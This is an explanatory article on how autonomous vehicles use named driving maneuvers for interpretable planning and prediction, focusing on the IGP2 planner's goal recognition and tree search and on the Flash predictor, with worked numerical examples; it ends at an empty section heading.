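# Driving maneuvers as the basis of interpretable planning and prediction in autonomous vehicles

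## What a driving maneuver is and why planners use it

In autonomous vehicle software, a driving maneuver is a named unit of driving behavior, such as following a lane, changing lanes, turning, giving way or stopping. Each maneuver has conditions for when it can start and when it ends. Some autonomous vehicles use maneuvers both to plan their own driving and to interpret the traffic around them, instead of working directly with steering angles and accelerations. Engineers build them this way because a short list of maneuvers leaves far fewer possible futures to compute, and because a person can read the resulting plan. For example, "change left, then follow the lane to the exit" is close to how a driver would describe it.

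### The driving stack

Engineers usually divide the software of an autonomous vehicle into stages, which together they call the stack. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar et al., 2024), a systematic review of 84 papers, divides the stack into perception, planning and prediction, and control. Perception uses cameras and other sensors to work out where the car is, where the lanes run and which objects are nearby. Prediction estimates where the other road users will go. Planning determines what the ego vehicle, the car that the system drives, should do in response. Control then issues the throttle, brake and steering commands that carry out the plan.

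*Design Space of Behaviour Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Ilievski, Sedwards and colleagues, 2019) divides planning into three layers. A mission planner picks the sequence of roads, much as a satellite navigation device does. Maneuvers belong to the middle layer, where a behavior planner picks discrete actions such as "go straight", "turn left" or "stop". A local planner then fits a smooth, safe trajectory that the car can physically drive. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) uses slightly different names for the same three layers and describes the arrangement as widely adopted.

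A trajectory is a path with a time or speed attached to each point. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) defines it as a function that gives the car's position on the road surface *t* seconds from now. Timing matters because two cars whose paths cross will not collide if they reach the crossing point ten seconds apart.

Position, speed, steering and acceleration are continuous quantities that can conveniently be grouped as "low-level variables". Kuznietsov and colleagues call acceleration and steering "state variables", while planning papers mostly treat them as actions. For example, *Driver Dojo* (2022), a test environment for learned drivers, calls throttle, brake and steering "control actions". The difference matters little, because a car's current acceleration describes its state, and the acceleration the planner commands for the next moment is an action.

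One reason to add a discrete layer to a continuous planning problem is that driving is already partly discrete, even before engineers simplify it. Ilievski and colleagues point out that a human driver's control is continuous, but driving also contains discrete episodes, which arise from road connections, signs, signals and encounters with other road users. For example, a driver at a junction with three exits has to choose one of them, and a car turning across traffic goes either before the oncoming van or after it.

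### A maneuver is an option

"Change lane left" is an example of a fully defined maneuver. It comes from IGP2, a planner built on a library of maneuvers and introduced in *Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Albrecht, Brewitt and colleagues, 2020). The maneuver can start only if there is a lane to the left of the car that runs in the same direction. While active, it supplies a path into that lane and a target speed at each point of the path. It ends once the car has reached the new lane and points along it.

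Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from numerical rewards which actions to take, has had a general form for units like this for a long time. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, call it an option and write it as a triple ⟨*I*, *π*, *β*⟩:

- *I*, the initiation set, contains the states in which the option can start.
- *π*, the policy, gives the probability of each low-level action in each state while the option runs.
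- *β*, the termination condition, gives for each state the probability that the option ends there.

Their example is "open the door". The initiation set *I* contains the states in which a door is present, the policy *π* is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the termination condition *β* is met when the door is open. The lane change has the same three parts. *I* contains every situation with a suitable lane to the left, *π* is the steering and speed control that tracks the path, and *β* is 0 until the car is straight in the new lane, when it becomes 1. A hand-written maneuver is thus an option that ends by a fixed rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes options as the most widely used formalism for extended actions, and it allows for this case when the structure of the domain is known.

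Two options can also be chained into a new option, *ab*, which runs *a* until it ends and then runs *b*. Macro actions in driving are chains of this sort, with the settings filled in from the road layout. In IGP2, "exit left" consists of following the lane up to the exit point, giving way to traffic in the relevant lanes, and turning left.

Sutton and colleagues use a toy problem to show how options speed up planning. Narrow hallways connect four rooms, each divided into a grid of cells. An agent can move one cell at a time, and a third of the time it slips in a wrong direction. They add eight hallway options, each of which takes the agent from anywhere in a room to one of that room's two exits. They then compute each cell's value, meaning how good it is as a starting point for reaching a goal, by working outward from the goal in repeated passes. With single moves alone, accurate values spread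 by one cell per pass. Adding the hallway options gives every cell in the rooms next to the goal an accurate value after one pass, and every cell in the building after two.

A planner restricted to a list of options finds the best plan that the list allows, which may be worse than the best plan there is. In the same experiments, Sutton and colleagues moved the goal to the middle of a room. The hallway options alone could no longer solve the task, because every one of them ends in a hallway, so the researchers had to put the single moves back. Similarly, a car that can only "follow lane", "change lane" and "stop" cannot plan to edge around a van parked half across the line. Sutton and colleagues also warn that extra options, used indiscriminately, can make planning slower.

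If the planner has a correct model of each option, meaning where the option will end, when, and what reward the agent will collect on the way, then the plan is guaranteed to achieve the value the planner computed for it. Such a model is easy to write down for a hallway. For a lane change, it has to include what the driver behind will do, so the guarantee depends on how well the planner predicts other people. This is partly why it matters that the agent can stop an option early. Sutton and colleagues show that an agent that reconsiders at every step, and breaks off an option when a better one becomes available, can do better than its original plan. A lane change is much less risky if the car can abandon it halfway.

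### How much the abstraction saves

Planning with maneuvers reduces the number of actions a planner has to choose from. In highway-env, an open driving simulator, a planner can control the same car through throttle and steering or through named commands. Farama's *Source code for highway_env.envs.common.action* shows that discretized throttle and steering have three settings each by default, which makes nine combinations. There are only five named commands (lane left, lane right, faster, slower, idle), and Farama's *Actions* explains that built-in speed and steering controllers carry them out.

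Suppose that a planner makes one of the nine low-level choices every 0.2 seconds and looks 8 seconds ahead. That is 40 choices in a row, and 9⁴⁰, or about 10³⁸, possible sequences. IGP2 has five kinds of macro action and searches at most five deep, which gives 5⁵, or 3,125. (Counting left and right versions separately makes seven macro actions and 16,807 sequences, which changes nothing important.)

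| What the planner chooses among | Choices per decision | Decisions in a row | Possible sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering and acceleration, every 0.2 s | 9 | 40 | about 1.5 × 10³⁸ |
| The same nine, but only five decisions | 9 | 5 | 59,049 |
| Five choices, but every 0.2 s | 5 | 40 | about 9 × 10²⁷ |
| Macro actions | 5 | 5 | 3,125 |

The middle rows show that nearly all of the saving comes from cutting the number of decisions from forty to five. Cutting the choices at each decision from nine to five helps, but on its own it leaves far too many sequences to search. *Efficient Uncertainty-aware Decision-making for Automated Driving Using Guided Branching* (2020) also uses few decisions to plan over the same 8-second horizon. It combines three lateral actions (keep lane, change left, change right) with three longitudinal ones (accelerate, maintain speed, decelerate), which again gives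 nine choices. Each choice lasts 2 seconds, so four cover the horizon, and there are 9⁴, or 6,561, possible sequences before any further pruning.

These numbers compare the sizes of two trees, not running times, since no planner enumerates 10³⁸ sequences. Planners that work on continuous quantities typically use numerical optimization, which improves a trajectory in small steps without listing the alternatives. This works well within one discrete choice but less well across several, because small adjustments to a plan for going before the van will not usually turn it into a plan for going after it. Macro actions also vary in length, so five of them may cover more or less than 8 seconds, and each requires simulating several seconds of traffic, which takes much more computation than a single 0.2-second step. But start conditions remove many branches from the macro-action tree, since a car in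 the leftmost lane, for example, cannot change left. These qualifications do not come close to closing a gap of some 34 orders of magnitude, but they do mean that the practical advantage over a good optimizer has to be measured.

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), most reinforcement learning planners still choose one-step actions or short commands, which limits how well they can represent long driving intentions. Treating a whole trajectory as a single action is also hard, because the learning problem grows with the trajectory's length. Extended actions are longer than one-step actions or short commands but shorter than a whole trajectory.

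The abstraction reduces accuracy. Ilievski and colleagues describe a trade-off between the fidelity of decisions and the computation they require. In their example, the behavior planner and the local planner are separate modules, so the behavior planner may pick a maneuver that the local planner cannot execute safely. To prevent this, the behavior planner has to solve part of the trajectory problem. This duplicates work, and the two modules can still reach conflicting solutions.

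### Interpretable by design

So far the case for maneuvers has been about computation. In *Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving*, a plain-language account of IGP2, Brewitt (2020) also gives tractability as the reason for using predefined maneuver sequences. The claim that maneuvers also make a car understandable is separate and depends on what "understandable" means.

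Kuznietsov and colleagues call a system interpretable if it is simple enough for a reasonably experienced user to understand both its output and the process that produced it. They reserve "interpretable by design" for an algorithm that is "inherently interpretable", meaning that anyone who studies its design can see how the inputs cause the outputs. They distinguish interpretability from explainability, in which a system provides an explanation as an additional output. This explanation may not reflect how the system reached its decision.

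Ante-hoc and post-hoc methods differ partly in timing. An ante-hoc method, in the review's terms, draws its explanation from the information the system used to decide. A post-hoc method runs after the decision and can be applied to any system, including a neural network that nobody can read. Suppose a car waits at a junction. If it uses a maneuver planner, an engineer can look up the values that the search assigned to "give way" and "turn now", and see that the car waited because the first was higher. If it uses a neural network, the engineer might fit a simpler model to the network's inputs and outputs, and that model might indicate that an approaching cyclist mattered most. This explanation may well be correct, but the method doesn't ensure that it is. According to the review, post-hoc explanations can be plausible without being faithful, that is, without identifying what produced the decision.

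According to the review, maneuvers are among the most common design choices in planners and predictors that are interpretable by design. It cites six of its fourteen papers on such planners and predictors as support. The literature search dates from September 2023, so this claim describes the field before the recent wave of driving models that generate language. The review found no end-to-end systems that were interpretable by design. An end-to-end system is a learned model, trained as a whole, that maps sensor data to a trajectory or to controls.

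The review also claims that maneuvers make decision-making tractable and interpretable. The arithmetic above supports the claim of tractability fairly well. The case for interpretability rests more on the nature of the labels than on findings, since only three papers in the class ran a user study. Two of the five reviewers, Gyevnar and Albrecht, also worked on IGP2, which may be relevant. The review does acknowledge that analyzing an interpretable system takes considerable AI expertise, which not all stakeholders have. Interpretable planning also doesn't explain errors in other parts of the system. If perception misses a motorcycle, the search tree can show why the planner chose to pull out, but not why perception missed the motorcycle.

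The reviewers also criticize interpretable designs for needing extensive domain knowledge, which they say may not scale to more complex decisions, though they don't measure how complex is too complex. Somebody has to decide which maneuvers exist and write the conditions for each, and that person can forget cases like the parked van described earlier.

Planners that choose among hand-written maneuvers now compete with two kinds of learned driving model. One kind outputs a maneuver before it generates a path. The other uses no maneuvers, and its decisions are explained only afterwards. Researchers disagree about whether each approach's explanations are true and useful to people, how much engineers must design by hand, how the computation grows as traffic gets denser, and how well each system drives.

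## Predicting other drivers from a library of maneuvers

A planner with a library of maneuvers still needs to predict traffic, because whether "turn left" is a good choice at a junction depends on what the other cars there will do next. In IGP2, Albrecht and colleagues use the same library to make these predictions. They start from the idea that predicting a driver's next maneuvers requires asking why the driver made the last ones.

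In the plain-language account of IGP2, Brewitt illustrates this with a car that has stopped at a junction despite having right of way, while the ego vehicle waits to pull out and turn left. A program that identifies only the other car's current maneuver, "give way", can't predict what the car will do once that maneuver ends. A program that also infers why the car stopped can predict its next move. A driver going straight on would have had no need to stop, but a driver turning across the path of an oncoming car would. The stopped car will therefore probably wait until the oncoming car has passed and then turn off without crossing the ego vehicle's path, so the ego vehicle can go now.

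When IGP2 appeared in 2020, one alternative was a neural network trained on recorded traffic. Brewitt objects that such networks are uninterpretable, need a lot of data and can take a lot of computation to run. Albrecht and colleagues add that it is difficult to get interpretable predictions from them in a form that planners can easily use. Another alternative was to plan one full trajectory to each possible destination and check whether the car follows it. Albrecht and colleagues object that a driver has to match the trajectory rather closely before this method can predict the destination with confidence. IGP2 keeps the destinations, which it calls goals, but compares how good the driving so far has been for reaching each goal rather than how closely it matches one trajectory.

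The method assumes that every vehicle is heading for one of a finite set of goals and follows a plan made of maneuvers from the library to get there.

### Seven maneuvers and their combinations

IGP2 has seven maneuvers: follow lane, change lane left, change lane right, turn left, turn right, give way and stop. It models every vehicle as executing one of them at any moment. Some maneuvers have parameters that the macro action sets, such as the point at which "follow lane" ends.

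| Macro action | Extra start condition | Maneuvers, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | None | Follow lane to the end of the visible lane |
| Continue to next exit | The car is in a roundabout and not in the outer lane | Follow lane to the next exit point |
| Change left or right | There is a lane on that side | Follow lane until the target lane is clear, then change lane |
| Exit left or right | An exit point lies ahead on the same lane, in the correct direction | Follow lane to the exit point, give way to the relevant lanes, turn |
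| Stop | A stopping goal lies ahead on the current lane | Follow lane until close to the stopping point, then stop |

A macro action can start when its first maneuver can start and the extra condition holds, and it ends when its last maneuver ends. For example, "exit right" begins with "follow lane", which in IGP2's released code requires only that the car is in a drivable lane. The extra condition is that an exit to the right lies ahead on that lane. The last maneuver is the right turn. By default, a maneuver ends when the car reaches the last point of its trajectory, according to IGP2's programming guide *Adding new behaviour*.

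These conditions limit what the system can predict as well as what it can plan. For instance, the code does not allow "stop" to start inside a junction. This rule is sensible for the ego vehicle, but it leaves the system with no suitable action to predict for a van that has broken down in the middle of a crossing.

### From a maneuver to a trajectory

IGP2 turns each maneuver into a path that a car can follow, with a speed for each point. The path is a smooth curve, a Bézier spline, fitted to points from the road map. Rules of thumb set the speeds. In the released code, these depend on how sharply the path bends and on the vehicle in front, with a minimum of 3 and a maximum of 10 (evidently in meters per second, so about 11 to 36 km/h).

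The speeds of neighboring maneuvers may not fit together. If "follow lane" has a target of 10 m/s and the turn after it a target of 4 m/s, the target drops at a single point, and no car can do that. IGP2 therefore adjusts the speeds across the whole chain, a step that Albrecht and colleagues call velocity smoothing. Let *x*ₜ be the car's distance along the path at step *t*, *v*ₜ its speed, and κ(*x*) the target speed at distance *x*. The system looks for the distances and speeds that minimize

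Σ |*v*ₜ − κ(*x*ₜ)| + λ Σ |*v*ₜ₊₁ − *v*ₜ|

The left-hand sum penalizes departures from the target speeds, and the right-hand sum penalizes changes of speed. The weight λ, which is 10 in the experiments, balances the two. The constraints require each distance to follow from the previous distance and the speed. The speed must stay positive, below a maximum, and no higher than the target at that point, and it may change only as fast as the car can accelerate or brake.

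Because of this last constraint, the car has to finish braking before the turn begins. If it can brake at 3 m/s², slowing from 10 to 4 m/s takes 2 seconds and 14 meters, so in the smoothed plan the car starts braking at least 14 meters before the turn. When another driver brakes well before an exit, that is evidence that they will take it, because the braking matches the smoothed plan for that exit.

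### Recognizing a goal by inverse planning

Inverse planning infers a goal from observed actions by finding the goal for which a planner would have chosen them. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), a paper on robots that learn from demonstrations, describes the Bayesian form, which models the observed behavior as the output of a more or less rational planner and inverts that planner to infer the intention. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a survey, uses the term in another sense, to mean learning the reward function itself from observed driving. In IGP2, the reward function is given and only the goal is unknown.

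For each nearby vehicle, IGP2 first lists possible goals. These are the ends of the vehicle's current road and of the roads that connect to it, as far as the ego vehicle can see. Some goals also depend on the traffic. In one test scenario, a car approaching a queue at a traffic light stops before closing the gap. IGP2 then adds stopping at that spot as a goal, which is how it represents a driver who is holding back to let the ego vehicle merge.

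A detector then gives a probability to each maneuver the vehicle may be executing. IGP2 repeats the remaining steps for every maneuver with a probability above zero. Each time, it assumes that the vehicle completes the maneuver before doing anything else, since a car halfway through a lane change may have different goals from one following its lane.

Next, the system runs two A\* searches for each goal. A\* builds plans out of macro actions and always extends the partial plan with the shortest estimated total driving time. This estimate adds the driving time so far to the time the rest would take in a straight line at the speed limit. No permitted route can be quicker, so the estimate is never too high, which guarantees that A\* finds the quickest plan the library allows. One search starts from the state in which the ego vehicle first observed the other car, and gives the trajectory of a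 driver who had this goal all along. The other starts from the car's current state, and IGP2 appends its result to the trajectory the car has actually driven.

The system then scores the two complete trajectories with the same reward function, a weighted sum of driving time, jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes), path curvature and distance to the vehicle in front. Let *r̂* be the reward of the ideal drive and *r̄* the reward of the real drive with its best completion. The difference *r̄* − *r̂* shows how much reward the driver has lost so far if this is the goal. A difference near zero means the driver has behaved much as someone with that goal would, while a large negative difference means the driving would have been wasteful.

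Bayes' rule turns the gaps into probabilities:

*p*(goal | driving) ∝ exp(β(*r̄* − *r̂*)) × *p*(goal)

The last factor is the prior, the probability of the goal before anyone has observed the driving. It is the same for every goal in the experiments, though IGP2's code also accepts priors measured from data. The factor β, which has nothing to do with the termination condition of an option, determines how strictly the system expects drivers to be rational. Albrecht and colleagues set it to 1. A goal that the car cannot reach gets probability zero. (Their paper prints the exponent with a minus sign, which would suit costs but with rewards would favor the goal that fits worst. The version above agrees with Brewitt's description in words, in which a smaller difference makes a goal more likely.)

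Finally, IGP2 divides each goal's probability among several plans for reaching it. A\* keeps searching for a fixed time and, in the experiments, returns up to two plans per goal. The probability of a plan with reward *r* is proportional to exp(γ*r*), again with γ = 1, so better plans get more probability but the others still get some.

A\* minimizes driving time alone, while the reward also counts comfort and spacing, so the "ideal" drive is the quickest one, which may not have the highest reward. The searches also assume that the remaining traffic keeps its lane and speed, and they do not check for collisions. If a driver brakes for a dog that IGP2 has no information about, IGP2 has to attribute the braking to one of the listed goals, and it will tend to overestimate the probability of a turn.

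### A worked example

In the roundabout scenario, the ego vehicle is waiting to enter while another car, already in the roundabout, moves from the inner lane to the outer lane and slows down. Suppose the other car has two possible goals, the south exit and a later exit, with equal priors. The reward gaps below are invented for illustration.

| Goal | Gap *r̄* − *r̂* | exp(gap), with β = 1 | Probability |
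|---|---|---|---|
| South exit | −0.2 | 0.819 | 0.86 |
| Later exit | −2.0 | 0.135 | 0.14 |

Dividing each value in the third column by their sum, 0.954, gives the probabilities. With equal priors, only the difference between the gaps matters, and here it is 1.8, which makes the south exit about six times (e¹·⁸) as likely as the later one. With β = 2, the probability of the south exit would be 0.97, and with β = 0.5 it would be 0.71. The prior can matter as much as β. If only one car in five took the south exit on an ordinary day, the probability would fall from 0.86 to 0.60.

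The prediction can be put into words: "The car will probably take the south exit, because it has moved to the outer lane and slowed down, which would have made little sense if it were going further round." The first half of the sentence expresses the 0.86, and the second half expresses the gap of −2.0. The gap is large because a driver bound for the later exit would have lost time by changing lanes and slowing down so soon.

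An engineer can also check the sentence against its source. When a user clicks on a vehicle, the viewer in IGP2's *Goal Recognition* displays two planned trajectories for every goal, one from the vehicle's initial position and one from its current position. The code's log lists each goal's probability and the macro actions that lead to it. Albrecht and colleagues put the predictions into words in a figure caption, but their paper describes no component that would write such sentences automatically.

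The probabilities can also look fairly confident when the driving fits none of the listed goals, and this would not be visible in the finished sentence. If the gaps were −5 and −6, for example, the driving would fit neither goal, but the probabilities would be 0.73 and 0.27. The driver might be looking for a parking space. Bayes' rule compares only the goals on the list, and the usual formulation of goal recognition, which *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) also adopts, assumes that the correct goal is among them. According to *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, Bayesian approaches of this kind typically consider only a finite set of goals or simple symbolic ones. IGP2's code does store the likelihoods before scaling them to add up to one, so a programmer could use very low values as a warning. Brewitt mentions detecting unfamiliar goals and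 maneuvers as a possible extension.

### How well the goal recognition did

Albrecht and colleagues tested goal recognition in four simulated scenarios: the roundabout, the queue at the traffic light, a junction much like the one described at the start, and a road on which a car cuts in front of the ego vehicle before turning off. They ran each scenario 100 times, varying the vehicles' starting positions by up to 10 meters and their initial speeds between 5 and 10 m/s. In every run, the probability of the true goal rose as evidence accumulated, though at different rates. According to Brewitt, it approached one in most cases before the car reached the goal.

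They also tested the system with part of the record missing. In the roundabout scenario and the one with the car that cuts in, they deleted the entire lane change from the observed trajectory, and the system filled the gap with an A\* search from the last point before it to the first point after it. The probability of the true goal was slightly lower than with the full record, but the system still recognized the goal. This is a good result, since the sensors will sometimes lose sight of a car for a few seconds. It is not very surprising, however, because the record still showed the car in one lane before the gap and in another after it, so only the details of the lane change were missing.

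A more serious limitation is that the simulated drivers used the same maneuvers as the predictor. Hand-written rules picked maneuvers from IGP2's own library and steered each car to its goal. This setup guaranteed that every vehicle followed a plan from the library, as the predictor assumes, and that its goal was of a kind the goal generator could list. Real drivers drift across lanes, miss their exits and change their minds. The experiments show that the inference works when its assumptions hold, which was not obvious beforehand, but they are weak evidence that it works in real traffic. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* addresses a similar problem with test data in goal recognition. It proposes generating data from several plans per goal, so that the biases of any one planner have less effect.

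Albrecht and colleagues also simulated the maneuver detector. It assigned a probability of 0.9 to the car's true maneuver and divided the remaining 0.1 among the others, so it always ranked the true maneuver first. A real detector has to work from noisy positions, and it will make its worst mistakes early in a maneuver, when a forecast is most valuable. Their paper leaves the details of detection out of scope but suggests an existing statistical method for finding when one maneuver changes to another.

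The IGP2 paper also lists human irrationality as a subject for future work. A small β makes the system more tolerant of odd driving in general, but it does not help with a driver who is odd in a consistent way, such as one who always moves to the outer lane two exits early. IGP2 would keep inferring from this habit that the driver intends to leave.

### Flash: learned speeds on a hand-written list of goals

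Recorded traffic is a harder test. IGP2's recognition module can run on recordings from junctions and roundabouts, but the highway evidence comes from a related system, *Flash* (Antonello, Dobre and colleagues, 2022). *Flash* keeps the list of goals and the Bayesian inference, but learns from data how fast cars will go. Albrecht co-wrote the paper, and most of the team worked at Five AI, the company that also took part in IGP2.

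On a highway, a car has few possible goals. It can stay in its lane, either returning to the center or keeping its current offset, or it can change to a neighboring lane, enter the highway or leave it. Flash reads these options from a detailed map. It then needs a motion profile, which is a sequence of future speeds. Cars on a congested highway constantly adjust their speed to one another, which is difficult to capture in simple rules.

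To predict how far a car will travel, Flash uses twenty small neural networks, each with two layers of 64 and 32 neurons. Four of them handle lane following, with zero, one, two or three vehicles in front. The other sixteen handle lane changes, one for each combination of zero to three vehicles in front and zero to three vehicles on the side the car is moving to. Each network receives the speeds, accelerations and types of the vehicles concerned, and some distances between them. It outputs the predicted distance traveled after one, two, three, four and five seconds, with an uncertainty for each.

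A classical steering rule, pure pursuit, then turns the path and speeds into a trajectory. It finds the point on the path 10 meters ahead and computes the steering angle that would take the car there along a circular arc. Flash simulates a car that steers this way and limits its acceleration to 6 m/s² and its jerk to 10 m/s³, so it cannot predict a movement that exceeds these limits. Without this constraint, the networks' speeds would have exceeded the jerk limit about 241,000 times and the acceleration limit 38 times on about 840,000 samples.

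Flash infers goals more simply than IGP2, which compares a car's real drive with an ideal one. Flash checks where the trajectory it predicted for each goal a moment ago would have put the car by now, and compares this with the car's observed position and direction of travel. If the car is 0.8 meters to one side of the predicted position, the goal's likelihood is about 0.14 times what it would be for a perfect match. Flash also lowers the probability of goals that would require hard cornering. After each update it mixes in a 10% share of a uniform distribution over the goals, so no goal's probability falls to zero. Antonello and colleagues add this step because drivers change their goals, for example when they pull out to overtake and then want to pull back in. IGP2's formula has no such step and scores each goal against everything the car has done since the ego vehicle first detected it.

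In one example of this inference, a car leaves the I-80 highway in California. At first, "follow lane" is most likely, because either alternative would mean cornering hard. As the car begins to turn toward the exit, "change left" becomes very unlikely within a couple of observations. "Follow lane" remains plausible a little longer, since the car is still near the center of its lane, but then "exit right" becomes more likely. The images are 0.2 seconds apart, so the whole process takes well under a second.

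For their main test, Antonello and colleagues used NGSIM, a standard set of vehicle trajectories extracted from camera footage of two American highways. Each method was given 3 seconds of driving and predicted the next 5. The table gives the root mean square error in meters for the trajectory each method ranked most likely. This is roughly the average distance between the predicted and actual positions, with extra weight on large errors. CSP(M), PiP and SAMMP are neural networks.

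| Time ahead | Constant velocity | CSP(M) | PiP | SAMMP | Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 2 s | 1.82 | 1.27 | 1.18 | 1.13 | 1.15 |
| 3 s | 3.17 | 2.13 | 1.94 | 1.88 | 1.84 |
| 4 s | 4.80 | 3.22 | 2.88 | 2.81 | 2.64 |
| 5 s | 6.70 | 4.64 | 4.04 | 3.98 | 3.62 |

With a hand-written list of goals, Flash was as accurate on this test as the best end-to-end neural network of the time over one or two seconds, and 9% better at five. Training its twenty networks took about half an hour on an ordinary processor, compared with 17.5 hours on a high-end graphics card for another recent predictor. Flash takes about 5.5 milliseconds to make a prediction for each vehicle.

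It is harder to say how much of this is due to inverse planning and how much to the learned speeds, because Antonello and colleagues do not report an overall error for Flash with its networks replaced by constant speeds. They found that speed prediction contributed most to the overall error, and the networks clearly beat simple physics at that task. For lane changes, the networks' error in the distance traveled after 5 seconds was 7.14 meters, against 10.09 meters for constant velocity. The networks did best in dense traffic, where the error fell to about 5 meters with three vehicles alongside, probably because a driver who is hemmed in has fewer ways to change lanes.

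The networks also make Flash less interpretable than IGP2. An engineer can see why Flash gave the exit a higher probability than the lane, but not why a network predicted that the car would slow down. Since each network performs one narrow task, the engineer can at least identify which one was wrong and retrain it alone.

*X-TRACK* (2025), which presents another trajectory predictor, finds significant annotation errors in the NGSIM recordings that result in physically implausible motion. Antonello and colleagues also show a recorded trajectory of this kind, next to a smoother prediction from Flash. In such cases, part of the measured prediction error comes from mistakes in the data.

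Flash is probably no longer the most accurate predictor on NGSIM. *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports an average error of 1.67 meters, down from 1.74 for the best earlier method. Flash's five values average 1.95 meters, though the two test sets may not be identical. The 2026 method still uses maneuvers, and its error is measured on the trajectory that belongs to its most probable maneuver.

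Accuracy in ordinary highway traffic is also a poor guide to accuracy in unusual situations. *SIREN-Bench* (2026) tests predictors on encounters with emergency vehicles. There, assuming constant velocity gives a mean error of 5.56 meters at 5 seconds, while CSP has an error of 8.47 meters, even though a version of CSP easily beats constant velocity in the table above. All the other learned predictors in that comparison also do worse than constant velocity. Flash was not included, but it might well have struggled, since a driver who squeezes onto the shoulder to let an ambulance through is not pursuing any of the goals on its list.

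## Choosing the car's own maneuvers by search

The ego vehicle's best maneuver depends on more than the probable goals of other cars. If the car ahead will probably take the next exit but may go straight on, the ego vehicle can stay behind it or change lanes, and the better choice depends on what both cars do over the next several seconds. IGP2 chooses by Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which simulates many possible futures and runs most of its simulations on the choices that have done well so far. In the simulations, the ego vehicle chooses among the same macro actions that IGP2 uses to predict other cars.

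### How the search works

Each simulation starts from the current traffic. For every other vehicle, IGP2 samples a current maneuver, then a goal, then a trajectory to that goal, using the probabilities it has already computed. In the roundabout example, the other car had a 0.86 probability of taking the south exit, so it would leave there in about 26 of 30 simulations and drive further round in the rest.

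IGP2 then builds a plan for the ego vehicle, one macro action at a time. It picks a macro action whose start conditions hold and simulates the traffic until that action ends. In the simulation, the other vehicles follow the trajectories IGP2 sampled for them, and a car-following formula keeps each vehicle at a distance from the one in front. If the ego vehicle has neither crashed nor reached its goal, IGP2 picks another macro action, up to a total of five.

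The picking follows UCB1, a standard rule for dividing trials among options of uncertain value. In its usual form, it chooses the option with the highest score

*Q* + *c* √(ln *N* / *n*)

*Q* is the option's value so far, *n* is how many times the search has tried that option in this situation, and *N* is how many times it has tried any option there. The constant *c*, often √2, determines how strongly the rule favors rarely tried options.

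Suppose the ego vehicle is in the right lane behind a car that may be about to exit, and the search has run ten simulations (the numbers are invented). Six began with "continue" and have a value of 0.30, three began with "change left" and have a value of 0.10, and one began with "exit right", which leads away from the goal and has a value of −1. The scores are 1.18, 1.34 and 1.15, respectively. The next simulation begins with "change left" because it has the highest score. "Continue" has done better so far, but three trials are too few to rule out "change left".

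When a simulation ends, IGP2 gives it a reward. If the ego vehicle reached its goal, the reward is the weighted sum of driving time, comfort and spacing that also serves for goal recognition. A crash earns a fixed penalty, and so does running out of depth before reaching the goal. IGP2 then passes the result back up the tree and updates the value of every macro action in the plan:

*Q* ← *Q* + (1/δ) (target − *Q*)

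Here δ is the number of times the search has chosen this macro action in this situation. For the last macro action in the plan, the target is the reward. For earlier ones, it is the highest value among the macro actions that could come next.

Suppose a plan consists of "continue" and then "change left", and the first simulation ends in a crash, with a reward of −1. Since δ is 1, this reward replaces the previous value of "change left". In the second simulation, the other car turns off, the ego vehicle reaches its goal, and the reward is 0.4. The new value is −1 + ½ (0.4 + 1) = −0.3, which is the average of the two rewards.

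The value of "continue", one level up, also starts at −1. If "change left" is the only macro action that can follow it, its target in the second simulation is −0.3, and its value becomes −1 + ½ (−0.3 + 1) = −0.65. This is still below the target because half of it comes from the first simulation. If several macro actions could follow, the target would use only the best one, since the car could choose it.

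Albrecht and colleagues run 30 simulations per search and repeat the search once a second. After each search, the ego vehicle executes the macro action with the highest value at the tree's root, which represents the current situation.

Thirty simulations are enough to compare a few options in likely traffic, but too few to find rare dangers reliably. A behavior with a probability of 2% is missing from more than half of thirty-simulation searches (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55). If an option gets only ten of the simulations, the behavior is missing from those ten over 80% of the time. The car searches again a second later with new samples, so one of the next few searches will probably include the behavior, but by then the car may already be halfway across the junction.

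In the experiments, a crash receives the same penalty, −1, as failing to arrive within five macro actions. If a quick plan earned a reward of 0.4 whenever it worked and a cautious plan always earned 0.3, the search would choose the quick plan as long as it crashed in fewer than about 7% of simulations. With a crash penalty of −10, the limit would be about 1%. Whoever sets the crash penalty therefore decides how much risk the car will take to save time, and the method doesn't determine the right value.

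### Reading the finished tree

After 30 simulations, the tree contains the options that were open to the car, their values, and the simulated futures that produced those values. The top level for the car behind a possible exiter might look like this (the numbers are again invented):

| Option | Times tried | Value | What happened in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change left | 18 | 0.52 | The ego vehicle usually passes the other car as it slows for the exit |
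| Continue | 10 | 0.31 | The ego vehicle usually has to brake behind the other car |
| Exit right | 2 | −1 | The ego vehicle leaves its route and never reaches the goal |

An engineer can see from the table that the car changed lanes because the alternative would probably have meant braking. The engineer can also trace "usually" to the goal probabilities, and those to the other car's observed driving. Albrecht and colleagues give nearly the same explanation for a similar scenario: the ego vehicle predicts that the car in front will exit, which requires a significant slowdown, and switches lanes to avoid slowing down too.

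The table would also help locate a mistake. If the other car never meant to exit, the prediction was wrong. If the prediction was right but "continue" had the higher value, the weights in the reward may be wrong. If the best option is missing from the table, either its start condition was not met or nobody wrote it.

Some decisions, however, are not visible at this level. "Exit left" contains its own "give way", so the tree has one branch for turning left at a junction, not separate branches for going now and going later. The condition that ends "give way" determines when the car pulls out. To find out why the car waited four seconds, an engineer has to examine that condition and the simulated traffic.

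### Driving times and collisions

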